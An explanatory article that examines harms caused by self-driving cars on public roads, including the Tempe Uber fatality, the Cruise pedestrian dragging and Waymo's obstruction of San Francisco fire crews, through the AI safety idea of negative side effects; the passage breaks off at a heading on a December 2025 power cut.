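# Unintended harms of self-driving cars on public roads, and what they teach about avoiding side effects

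## What counts as a negative side effect of a self-driving car?

A self-driving car is a vehicle that computers drive, with no person steering, braking or watching the road. Companies tested such cars on public streets for years with a trained employee behind the wheel, and some now sell rides in cars with an empty driver's seat. The best-known operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In a February 2026 company post, *Advice, not control*, Waymo reported that its fleet of 3,000 vehicles drives over four million miles and provides more than 400,000 rides a week.

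Engineers test self-driving cars before launch against the dangers they can think of, but some harmful behaviour becomes apparent only once the cars share streets with people who did not agree to take part in a test. Artificial intelligence researchers use the term "negative side effect" for much of this behaviour, though it fits some cases better than others.

### How a driverless car gets down the street

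The driving software repeats the same steps many times a second, starting with sensing. Cameras, radar and lidar (which bounces laser light off nearby objects) detect what surrounds the car, and satellite positioning gives its rough location. The software merges these signals into one picture of the scene, a process called sensor fusion, because each sensor has weaknesses. Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 article *Self-Driving Cars Can Handle Neither Rain nor Sleet nor Snow* described cameras as useless in fog and heavy snow, lidar as easily scattered by raindrops, and radar as poor at telling a pedestrian from a seagull.

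Then the software predicts where each object will be in the next few seconds. A good prediction depends on a good label, since a cyclist, a parked van and a bird move very differently. Next it plans a path and speed by scoring the options on such things as progress, comfort, traffic rules and distance from other road users, and picking the best. Finally it sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes. Some newer systems combine several of these steps in one neural network, but the tasks are the same. For side effects, the scoring deserves the most attention, because an effect that isn't counted in the score has no influence on which path and speed the planner picks.

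A driverless car may drive only within its operating conditions, meaning the places, speeds, weather and times for which its operator has approval. In 2018 Waymo was testing in 25 cities but carried passengers from outside the company only around sunny Phoenix.

Even inside those limits, the software sometimes cannot classify a scene with enough confidence or find an acceptable way past an obstruction. The car can then request remote assistance, which is information or advice from a distant human while the car continues to drive itself. According to Waymo, its agents answer specific requests and do not continuously monitor the cars, and the software can use or reject their advice. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time. Only the companies know how often the cars request help. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for this figure in an early 2026 inquiry, published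 by his office as *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all seven declined to answer.

Companies differ in whether their remote staff can drive a car or only advise it. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo denied any remote driving, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), though some of its US staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a travel lane at 2 miles per hour. The company said they had done this only in training. If the connection drops or lags too long, several companies' cars seek a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop, typically at the side of the road. The stopped car may still block other people.

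Driver assistance is a different product from a self-driving car, even when the two look alike from outside. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard for the industry's vocabulary, defines six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* explains that a Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take control at any time. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system does all of the driving while it is on. Level 3 still needs a person who will take over on request. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop without one, and it works only within set operating conditions. Level 5 has no such limits. Driverless taxis are Level 4, so nobody in the car is responsible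 for correcting a swerve, as the driver of a Level 2 car would be.

### The vase and the puddle

The idea of a side effect came to this subject from machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose reward depends only on moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path, and the robot will probably knock it over because that is quicker than going round. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list in advance everything worth sparing. More generally, the paper argues, an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to everything else, so a machine that optimises it will accept a major disruption in exchange for a tiny gain on its task. The designer really wanted the robot to do the task "subject to common-sense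 constraints on the environment".

The most useful definition for cars comes from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), a survey revised for *AI Magazine* in 2021. The survey defines a negative side effect as an undesired effect of a system's actions that occurs in addition to the intended effects when the system operates in the open world. It concentrates on effects that people discover only after deployment. These can arise because the environment has features nobody anticipated, a software upgrade has consequences nobody foresaw, or the developers and users come from different cultures.

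Their opening example is a car that its makers have carefully tested for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules. It drives through a puddle without slowing down and splashes the people on the pavement. Every component is working. The car drives fast through the water because that is the best way to minimise travel time.

Some invented numbers show how the error arises. Suppose a street takes 30 seconds at normal speed and 36 seconds if the car slows for the puddle. A planner that counts only travel time keeps its speed. It would do the same to save half a second, even with a whole school class at the kerb. Now suppose the designers add a penalty *c* for soaking somebody, measured in seconds of delay, and let *p* be the probability that somebody stands within reach of the spray. The expected total for driving on is now 30 + *pc*, and the total for slowing is still 36 (assuming that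 a slow car splashes nobody), so the car slows whenever *pc* is greater than 6. If a soaking is as bad as a minute's delay, *c* is 60, and the car slows when the chance of splashing someone exceeds one in ten.

The repair looks trivial, but it needs two things that the original car may lack. The planner needs the cost *c*, and the software needs to represent puddles in the first place, because a penalty for splashing does nothing in a car that registers standing water as ordinary road. Somebody also has to think of puddles. (The authors cite no particular incident for this example, and it is best read as an illustration.)

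### Seven properties

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe side effects using seven properties. Most of their examples involve household robots, but all seven properties also apply to the side effects of self-driving cars.

Side effects range in severity from mild to safety-critical. A bumpy ride over potholes and harsh braking at stop signs, the two car behaviours in Saisubramanian's survey in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, are near the mild end. She concluded from 183 valid responses that users will tolerate mild to moderate effects but want them minimised, and are generally willing to take a longer route to avoid the bumps. Both behaviours affect the passenger, so the survey is little evidence of what a pedestrian would tolerate. The puddle is in the middle of the scale because it needs a remedy, but an operator is unlikely to take the fleet off the road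 over it. The paper conjectures that many side effects fall in this middle range. Safety-critical effects require the operator to suspend the service and redesign the system.

A side effect is reversible if the car or anyone else can undo it. The Transportation Trades Department, a labour federation, describes a 2023 case in its *Sample of Incidents Involving Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2023) in which a driverless Cruise taxi drove past cones and got stuck in wet cement. This is reversible because a road crew can pull out the car and smooth the cement again. A stationary taxi that delays a fire crew has an irreversible side effect, because nobody can restore the lost time.

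Whether a side effect is avoidable depends on what else the car could do. If every road to the destination has puddles, the car may be unable to make the trip without splashing someone, and the operator has to decide how much delay to accept to keep other people dry. Planning researchers call the loss of performance that a planner may accept its slack, and methods exist for learning how to use it.

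A behaviour that is rare across all trips can be constant in one neighbourhood. Kris Carter, who co-chaired the Boston mayor's office in charge of the city's test programme, said in Boston.com's *If self-driving cars want to transform cities, they'll have to figure out Boston first* (2018) that test cars had trouble working out what to do about double-parked vehicles. A car that hesitates behind them would rarely cause a problem in a quiet suburb, but it can hold up traffic every day in South Boston, where double parking is a local habit.

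Some side effects always follow from their conditions, while others are stochastic and follow only sometimes. A car driven fast through deep water will splash a person at the kerb almost every time. Quartz's *Seagulls* gives a driver-assistance example of the stochastic kind. Over 180 miles of tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a Tesla Model 3 braked unnecessarily or too cautiously on 12 occasions. In seven of these cases there were tree shadows on the road, though the car presumably crossed many other shadows without braking.

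Observability is whether the car's sensors and its internal description of the scene can register a side effect or the conditions that trigger it. The car may register an effect without recognising it as bad. For example, a rear camera may record water hitting someone's coat while nothing in the software marks this as undesirable. A person can supply that judgement by reporting the splash, provided the car can at least detect puddles.

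The last property, exclusivity, is about whether the side effect prevents the car from finishing its task. If a car stops for a flock of birds, its trip is visibly disrupted and its operator will notice. A car that splashes pedestrians still arrives on time. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that side effects that don't interfere with the task are typically difficult to identify at design time. Such effects stay difficult to identify afterwards because the trip record looks normal, so the operator has to hear about the splashing from the pedestrians.

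### Failures, attacks and seagulls

The definition is meant to exclude two kinds of harm. The first is harm from system failure, so if a car runs a red light because its camera has died, that is not a side effect. The second is harm from deliberate attack. Quartz reported that computer scientists had shown that fake graffiti on a stop sign could make recognition software read it as a speed-limit sign two-thirds of the time, and that patches of tape could fool it every time. If somebody did this at a real junction, the harm would be intended, so it would not count as a side effect.

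Misaligned objectives are harder to separate from side effects. In the value alignment problem, a machine's objective does not match what people value. Saisubramanian and colleagues grant that misaligned systems are more likely to produce side effects. But they deny that a side effect implies misalignment, and they use an example involving seagulls to argue this.

The company in that story, nuTonomy, began testing in Boston in January 2017 with a safety driver in each car. It had met no seagulls during its earlier tests in Singapore. Jalopnik's *Fahckin' Seagulls Menace Boston's Self-Driving Cars* relays what its chief executive, Karl Iagnemma, told the *Boston Globe*: a single bird was often small enough for the software to ignore, but a flock looked like one big object. The car slowed down, then drove on when the birds eventually flew off. The company trained its software on the birds,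 and nuTonomy (2017), its first quarterly report to the city, said that "we now identify them correctly". But by 2018, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, gulls were stopping the quiet electric cars by standing in the street, and the engineers had programmed the cars to creep forward slightly to startle them.

The objective in this story is good, because passengers, pedestrians and engineers all want a car that does not run into obstacles. The car's software was missing the fact that a gull will get out of the way if a car edges towards it. The engineers added that fact without changing the objective, and the problem went away. A side effect is therefore not always a sign of misalignment, since a system can have a good objective and an incomplete model of the world.

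The paper's second reason is weaker. Some side effects are unavoidable, and a user who learns about them may accept the system as it is, in which case, according to the paper, there is no value alignment problem. But the user of a robot taxi is the passenger, and the person it splashes is a pedestrian. Raji and Dobbe (2024) make this complaint about the technical literature in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They observe that side effects often fall on people with little influence over the system, and that those who control it sometimes knowingly set priorities that go against those people's interests. Amodei and colleagues had already called side effects a proxy for what really matters, negative externalities, which are costs that fall on others. On that view, the passenger's acceptance doesn't make the harm to the pedestrian acceptable.

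The two founding papers also disagree about what causes side effects, though neither emphasizes it. Amodei and colleagues attribute them to a wrong objective, which would remain a problem even with perfect learning and unlimited data. They treat bad decisions in surroundings unlike the training environment as a separate problem, distributional shift, which would include the gull example. Saisubramanian and colleagues count both as side effects because they define the term by what happens in the street, whatever the cause. That definition is sensible for the public, but an engineer still has to know the cause, since training on more bird photographs won't fix a planner whose objective leaves out puddles.

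### A repository with seven entries

Much of the early research on side effects used toy problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) included a test modelled on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a simulated agent should reach its goal without pushing a box where it can't be retrieved. Saisubramanian and colleagues wanted real cases, so they set up a public repository, *Negative Side Effects*, and invited anyone to contribute. Its web address was first at the University of Massachusetts and is now at Oregon State University, where Saisubramanian works.

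Oregon State University lists only seven entries: three about robot vacuum cleaners, two about cars, one about a voice assistant that ordered dollhouses after hearing a television, and one about Facebook's ad moderation. Saisubramanian contributed six and Kamar one. The most recent incident dates from November 2020, although the form for reporting new ones is still there.

Both car entries concern cars with a human at the wheel. In one, seagulls held up test cars. The entry dates the case to September 2018, well over a year after the first press reports. In this account the driver had to take over to startle the birds, a detail missing from the accounts in Bloomberg Businessweek and Quartz. The other entry concerns active lane-keeping, a driver-assistance feature that made some cars swerve left and right in search of the middle of the lane.

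The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of real harms involving AI, has incidents numbered past 1,700. They include reports of Waymo cars entering closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California and driving onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix. The database covers incidents of every sort, so readers have to work out for themselves which ones are side effects.

### When the harm is a crash

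Collisions are the hardest harms to classify as side effects or task failures. Avoiding people is part of driving, so a car that hits someone seems to have failed at its task rather than caused a side effect. The same difficulty arises with Saisubramanian and colleagues' example of a safety-critical side effect, a car that fails to detect a construction worker's hand gestures. Any driver has to follow a road worker's signals, so missing them looks like bad driving.

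The term "negative side effect" has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it means harm that the car causes, while pursuing its task, to something its model left out or gave too little weight. The puddle is a clear example. The gulls are a less clear one because the birds were unharmed and the main harm was to the trip itself, but the delay to traffic behind a stopped car would qualify. In the broad sense, the term covers any unintended harm the car causes, including harm from bad driving or broken parts.

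The cases that follow have to be judged by both the broad and the narrow sense. The broad sense groups a splash with a dead sensor, which doesn't help anyone who has to prevent the next case. The narrow sense suggests a remedy (add the missing thing to the model, or give it more weight) but could exclude many of the worst injuries on a technicality.

As a rough test, a harm is a side effect in the narrow sense if giving the software the missing general fact or the right weight, and changing nothing else, would have prevented it. The test does not always give a clear answer. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. According to Raji and Dobbe's summary, the software did not identify the pedestrian, who was crossing outside a crosswalk. If the sensors gave too poor a picture of her, that was a driving failure. If the designers had not accounted for people crossing outside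 crosswalks, the model was missing something, and her death was the same kind of side effect as the puddle, though far more severe. Only someone who has examined the software can say which it was.

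## What did investigators find when people were hit?

The death in Tempe was either a driving failure or a side effect in the narrow sense, depending on what the car's software registered. Uber gave the test car's data to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order a recall. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the last seconds before the crash in detail. The evidence on two later collisions is weaker. For San Francisco, it comes mostly from consultants the operator hired, and for Santa Monica, the NTSB has published only preliminary facts.

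### Tempe: three labels for one woman

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. The road was dry and had streetlights, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. Uber's car, a modified Volvo with one employee in the driver's seat, was approaching at about 44 miles per hour (mph), just under the limit of 45.

The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The system reported no sensor failure and tracked her until the crash. It went wrong in the next two steps, labeling her and predicting where she would go.

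| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
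| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its type. For example, the software assigned a vehicle in a lane the goal of continuing along it. It assigned no goal to an object labeled "other", so it treated that object as static. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

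Herzberg was walking towards the car's lane the whole time. But most times the software changed its label for her, it treated her as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted long enough to build up some tracking history, the software assumed she was travelling with the traffic and predicted that she would continue along the neighbouring lane. Neither prediction put her in front of the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was already partly in its lane, the car planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

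The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road when they were away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her speed and direction if it had kept labelling her as a pedestrian, but it never labelled her as one. The NTSB is not quite consistent about why. In one passage it describes a fault in labelling, in which the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk. In another it describes a fault in prediction, in which the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking.

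### The one-second delay

The software determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. It still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to wait.

The design defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or changing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed (a measure called jerk). In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or while the employee took over. It did not alert the employee at the start of that second. If braking within the limits could still prevent the crash afterwards, the car would brake as hard as they allowed. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard just to make the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact,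 and the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because of false alarms, which could throw the car into extreme manoeuvres for no reason. That was a reasonable worry. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. (The NTSB does not say how many of those followed needless braking.)

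A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows that the delay did less damage than the limits on braking. If the car had begun to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, with no delay, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because under the jerk limit the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and the same 0.71 g ceiling, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

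Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber's precautions against needless braking and conflicting commands had made the car worse at emergency stops, in some respects, than an unmodified Volvo.

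### The person in the driver's seat

All of this assumed that a human would step in. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical file from the same investigation, describes the operator as the primary countermeasure in an emergency. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Her last long look down began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg.

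The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight among the contributing factors. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. But it also cited a long line of research on "automation complacency", which shows that people are bad at watching for a machine's failures and get worse as the failures become rarer. Uber had made this monitoring harder about five months before the crash, when it removed the second employee from its test cars.

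Herzberg's death was partly a side effect in the narrow sense. The software lacked a general fact about the world, that people cross roads away from crosswalks, and this resembles the car that does not represent puddles. But it also mislabelled her and discarded her tracking history, which are ordinary driving failures. Uber reran the crash with its software of September 2018. The new version classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact, began braking more than four seconds before it, and avoided her. This is good evidence that better software would have saved her, but it doesn't show which change mattered most, because Uber had changed the labelling, the use of tracking history and the goals it assigned to pedestrians together.

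Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. Beside the crash site, the median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, with signs telling people not to cross. Uber even trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that played jaywalking pedestrians, but it had not designed the software to account for people like Herzberg.

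### San Francisco: the car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a car with no employee inside, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, struck a woman in San Francisco. Most of what is known about the mechanics of the crash comes from a root-cause analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) noted that the published analysis was heavily redacted and that Exponent was known for working with defendants. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the analysis's scattered timelines into one. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is considerably more critical of the car than Cruise's lawyers were.

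The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, the woman started across the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She was in the Cruise car's lane for 2.6 seconds, during which the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would leave the lane before it arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with a California rule that requires drivers to take care and to slow down, or otherwise act, to protect people in crosswalks. The incident may not have been isolated, since the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates defects and oversees recalls, found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

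The woman left the lane in time, but oncoming traffic then blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. When the Cruise car was 4.8 seconds from reaching her, its software was predicting paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. The software did not use these predictions because it did not factor in the possibility that the two would collide.

The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and its driver later fled. About two seconds after the impact, she entered the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. The car was traveling at 18.4 mph. At that speed, a car with good brakes can stop on dry asphalt in roughly 13 feet. According to Exponent's analysis, as Koopman cites it, the Cruise car would have avoided her completely if it had braked when she entered its lane. It sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel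 ran over her.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the consultants thought a human driver would have done better, but also that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman, however, quotes Exponent as listing the car's "lack of anticipation" among the contributing factors. The data support him. Nobody could have known that the Nissan would fail to brake, but a pedestrian stuck in a traffic lane with a car heading towards her is a good reason to slow down.

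### What a safe stop did to her

The Cruise car stopped 1.78 seconds after it struck the woman. A twentieth of a second later, it started driving again with her underneath.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), part of the software decided after a collision whether the car should stay where it was or pull over out of traffic. It based the decision on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software classified a frontal collision as a side collision and commanded the car to pull over.

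The mistake had several causes. The car's body hid much of the woman from the lidar, so the software estimated her position poorly just before and during the impact. Fox Business reports that an error about the car's own location also contributed. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them.

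The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because one wheel was spinning against the resistance of her body, which the software treated as a loss of traction. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had already started pulling over without waiting for them. Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her should not move until a human has at least approved the move.

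Pulling over is normally sensible, because a car that stops in a traffic lane after a minor bump blocks everyone behind it and may cause a second crash. But if somebody is under the car, the safest option is for it to stay where it is. The recall report gives the purpose of the manoeuvre as minimising safety risks "and other disruption". The manoeuvre was therefore meant partly to prevent one side effect, a blocked road, but it caused a much worse one. Calling the intended stop a "minimal risk condition" may have made this danger harder to notice. Koopman points out that neither such a stop nor the route to it is guaranteed to carry the least risk available.

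The first impact is a side effect only in the broad sense, because late braking and unreliable tracking are bad driving. The dragging fits the narrow sense better than anything that happened in Tempe. Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The car was carrying out its task, and its model did not include the possibility that a person who disappears in a collision is underneath the car. Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car stationary. The official recall form, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, has only "NR" under the cause, so it does not explain why the original software let the car move.

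Cruise could not easily have discovered this defect through test driving before launch. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury from the defect would recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet drives four million miles a week. At that mileage, a fleet with the same defect would have such a collision once every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

Cruise could have found the problem faster by thinking about it than by driving those miles. According to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Koopman cites, some Cruise staff considered tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". But the car didn't need to track her to detect a collision and stay stopped. There was also a precedent, which the NTSB had published nearly four years earlier. In Tempe, the impact had pushed Herzberg under the Uber car, which carried her along, and she came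 to rest 75 feet up the road.

California suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, in part over what the company had told regulators about the dragging, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities commission, describes the accident as the most severe in the company's history.

### Santa Monica: a child between two cars

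At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It then turned left onto 24th Street with nobody on board and struck a nine-year-old girl.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the facts released on 3 March, which the board still marked as preliminary in September. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, moved towards its front and crossed quickly between it and a large Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries. The car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb,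 so a human was involved before the car moved again, unlike in San Francisco.

The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet to the south. At 17 mph, a car covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB has not said how fast the Waymo car drove in the school zone. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 28 January. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), the main question is whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. NHTSA will also examine whether the car kept to speed limits and what it did after the impact.

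The two agencies describe the street a little differently. NHTSA says the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles nearby, while the NTSB describes a line of vehicles at a stop sign. Police said the girl crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from the guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. In each account, a line of vehicles hid her from the car, and the surroundings made it likely that children were nearby.

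### Which human driver?

Waymo claims that an attentive human driver would have hit the girl harder. The NTSB's preliminary facts don't include the impact speed or an estimate of what it would have been with a human driver, so for now this comparison is Waymo's own.

This kind of comparison places a simulated driver in the same scene and calculates the result. The car approaches at speed *u*, and the child becomes visible at distance *d*. The brakes take hold after a delay *t* and then slow the car with deceleration *a*. The car travels a distance *ut* before it starts to slow, so the impact speed *v* is given by *v*² = *u*² − 2*a*(*d* − *ut*). If the right-hand side is zero or less, the car stops in time.

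An example with invented numbers shows what such a model can and cannot establish. Suppose the child appears 25 feet ahead, and both the computer and a human driver brake at 0.8 g. A computer that approaches at 17 mph and takes 0.6 seconds to react hits her at about 7 mph. A human who approaches at the same speed and takes a full second hits her at almost 17 mph. The computer clearly does better at that speed, but a human with the same one-second delay who approached at 12 mph would stop more than a foot short of her.

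The answer depends heavily on what the simulated human was doing before the child appeared. If the simulated driver arrives at the same speed as the self-driving car, the comparison tests only reactions, and a computer should be faster. It leaves out the judgement that a careful driver, and not merely an attentive one, makes earlier on seeing a row of cars outside a school. NHTSA is asking about that judgement. Waymo could be entirely right about reactions, and a parent would still learn very little about whether the car should have been going 17 mph.

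The choice of human driver for comparison also mattered in the earlier cases. In Tempe, the NTSB's attentive driver approached at the Uber car's speed and still had seconds to spare, so comparing reactions was enough to fault the car's performance. Koopman objects that Exponent's account of the San Francisco case keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent did concede that an alert human would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

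Whether the Santa Monica collision is a side effect in the narrow sense also depends on the car's approach speed. Slowing from 17 to 12 mph over a 300-foot block adds five seconds. If the planner didn't slow down because it gave too little weight to children it could not see, the collision is a side effect in the narrow sense, like the puddle splash. If Waymo had weighed that risk properly and the girl was unlucky, it is a side effect only in the broad sense. Either way, the hazard was foreseeable before launch. Parents know that children dart out between cars at drop-off time, and the car had just made a drop-off at the school itself.

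## How have driverless cars disrupted emergency crews, traffic and neighbours?

A self-driving car can do harm without touching anybody, for example by stopping in front of a fire engine or holding up a bus, and its trip record may show only a delay. These cases come closest to the narrow sense of a side effect, because the car is often doing just what its designers specified. Much of the evidence comes from San Francisco, where Cruise and Waymo both ran driverless cars early on and city workers recorded the problems.

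### Fire engines, hoses and yellow tape

San Francisco recorded almost 600 incidents of driverless cars obstructing its streets between June 2022 and June 2023. *San Francisco’s Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023) gives this figure in asking the state to reconsider Waymo's permission to run a commercial service. Neither of the companies running the cars had to report or count such incidents, so the city relied on residents and workers who happened to call. Reports rose steeply from March 2023, which may be because there were more cars, the cars drove worse, or more people knew where to complain.

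The fire department's records cover fewer events but are more reliable, because its staff wrote them. By 7 August 2023 they had filed 55 reports of interference, which Mission Local (2023) published. Cars had blocked fire engines on their way to a call, driven into active emergency scenes, and touched or nearly touched firefighters and their equipment. Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters* describes robotaxis that drove through emergency tape into a street covered with storm-damaged electrical wires. With wires tangled around their roof sensors, the robotaxis then drove past emergency vehicles. Cars also blocked firehouse driveways twice, and another firehouse had to send an ambulance instead.

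*Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* (Kerr, 2023) describes police footage of a Waymo car inching towards a hose that firefighters had just filled with water. Officers got the car into park and waited for the company to collect it. In March 2023, a fire crew on Geary Street met two Cruise cars blocking a one-way road where several other cars were double-parked, according to San Francisco Fire Department (2023) reports. The crew was returning from a call, so the obstruction probably did little harm, but it might have done serious harm if the crew had still been on its way there.

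A human driver who is in the way will usually move when a firefighter waves, but an empty driverless car may not. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) says that crews first try hand signals, then try to reach the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the remote staff cannot move the car either, they may let the crew move it. Each step takes a firefighter away from the fire, which can double in size in one minute, according to Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson.

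The companies described less disruption. Waymo told a state hearing in August 2023 that it had needed to retrieve a car 58 times, with an average response time of 10 minutes. The city objected that this count left out every car that Waymo got moving again without sending people, and Nicholson said that some cars had interfered with a scene for 30 minutes. Waymo also said it had trained more than 900 of the city's police officers and firefighters. The city's slides for the hearing, City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), said that this training did not address the current problems and that the cars themselves needed better training, for example in recognising caution tape.

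### An arrest and a cat

Police scenes present a similar difficulty. In Los Angeles, several police vehicles had stopped in a street for a high-risk arrest, and the suspect was lying on the road when a Waymo car turned left and drove close by. *Entanglements and Unintended Consequences of Automated Vehicles* (Verstegen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes this among six cases collected from news reports and social media. Most human drivers would have seen the police cars and the man on the ground and gone another way. If Waymo's software detected all of this and merely found a gap wide enough to drive through, the manoeuvre was a side effect in the narrow sense. In that case, the car avoided every obstacle, but its model did not include the fact that an armed standoff needs far more room than a parked van.

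The animal cases are harder to classify. A Waymo car ran over and killed a shop's cat in San Francisco's Mission District in 2025, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). The death was a driving failure if the software didn't detect the cat, but a side effect in the narrow sense if the software detected it and gave it too little weight. The Boston test cars had the opposite fault: they waited for gulls that would have moved. Designers have to decide how much weight to give animals, because a planner that brakes hard for every small one will disturb its passengers and risk a rear-end collision.

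### One driver for a whole fleet

Some harms appear only when many cars do the same thing, whereas a single car caused the harm at the arrest and in the Mission District. On 10 August 2023, California's utilities commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand their paid services in San Francisco without a limit on fleet size. The next day, ten driverless cars obstructed traffic together in the city's North Beach district. A week later, after this and other incidents, the state's motor vehicle department asked Cruise to halve its fleet, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Update* (2023), a presentation by the county transportation authority (SFCTA).

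In October, SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023) explained that a fleet "shares a single driver", so good driving and driving errors may both multiply as the fleet grows. Human drivers make different mistakes at different moments, and traffic can usually flow around one confused person. The slides listed three events that could affect many cars together: power cuts that put out traffic signals, mobile network failures that separate cars from their remote staff, and faults in the fleet's software. San Francisco had such a power cut two years later, and Wuhan probably had such a network failure.

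### The December 2025 power cut

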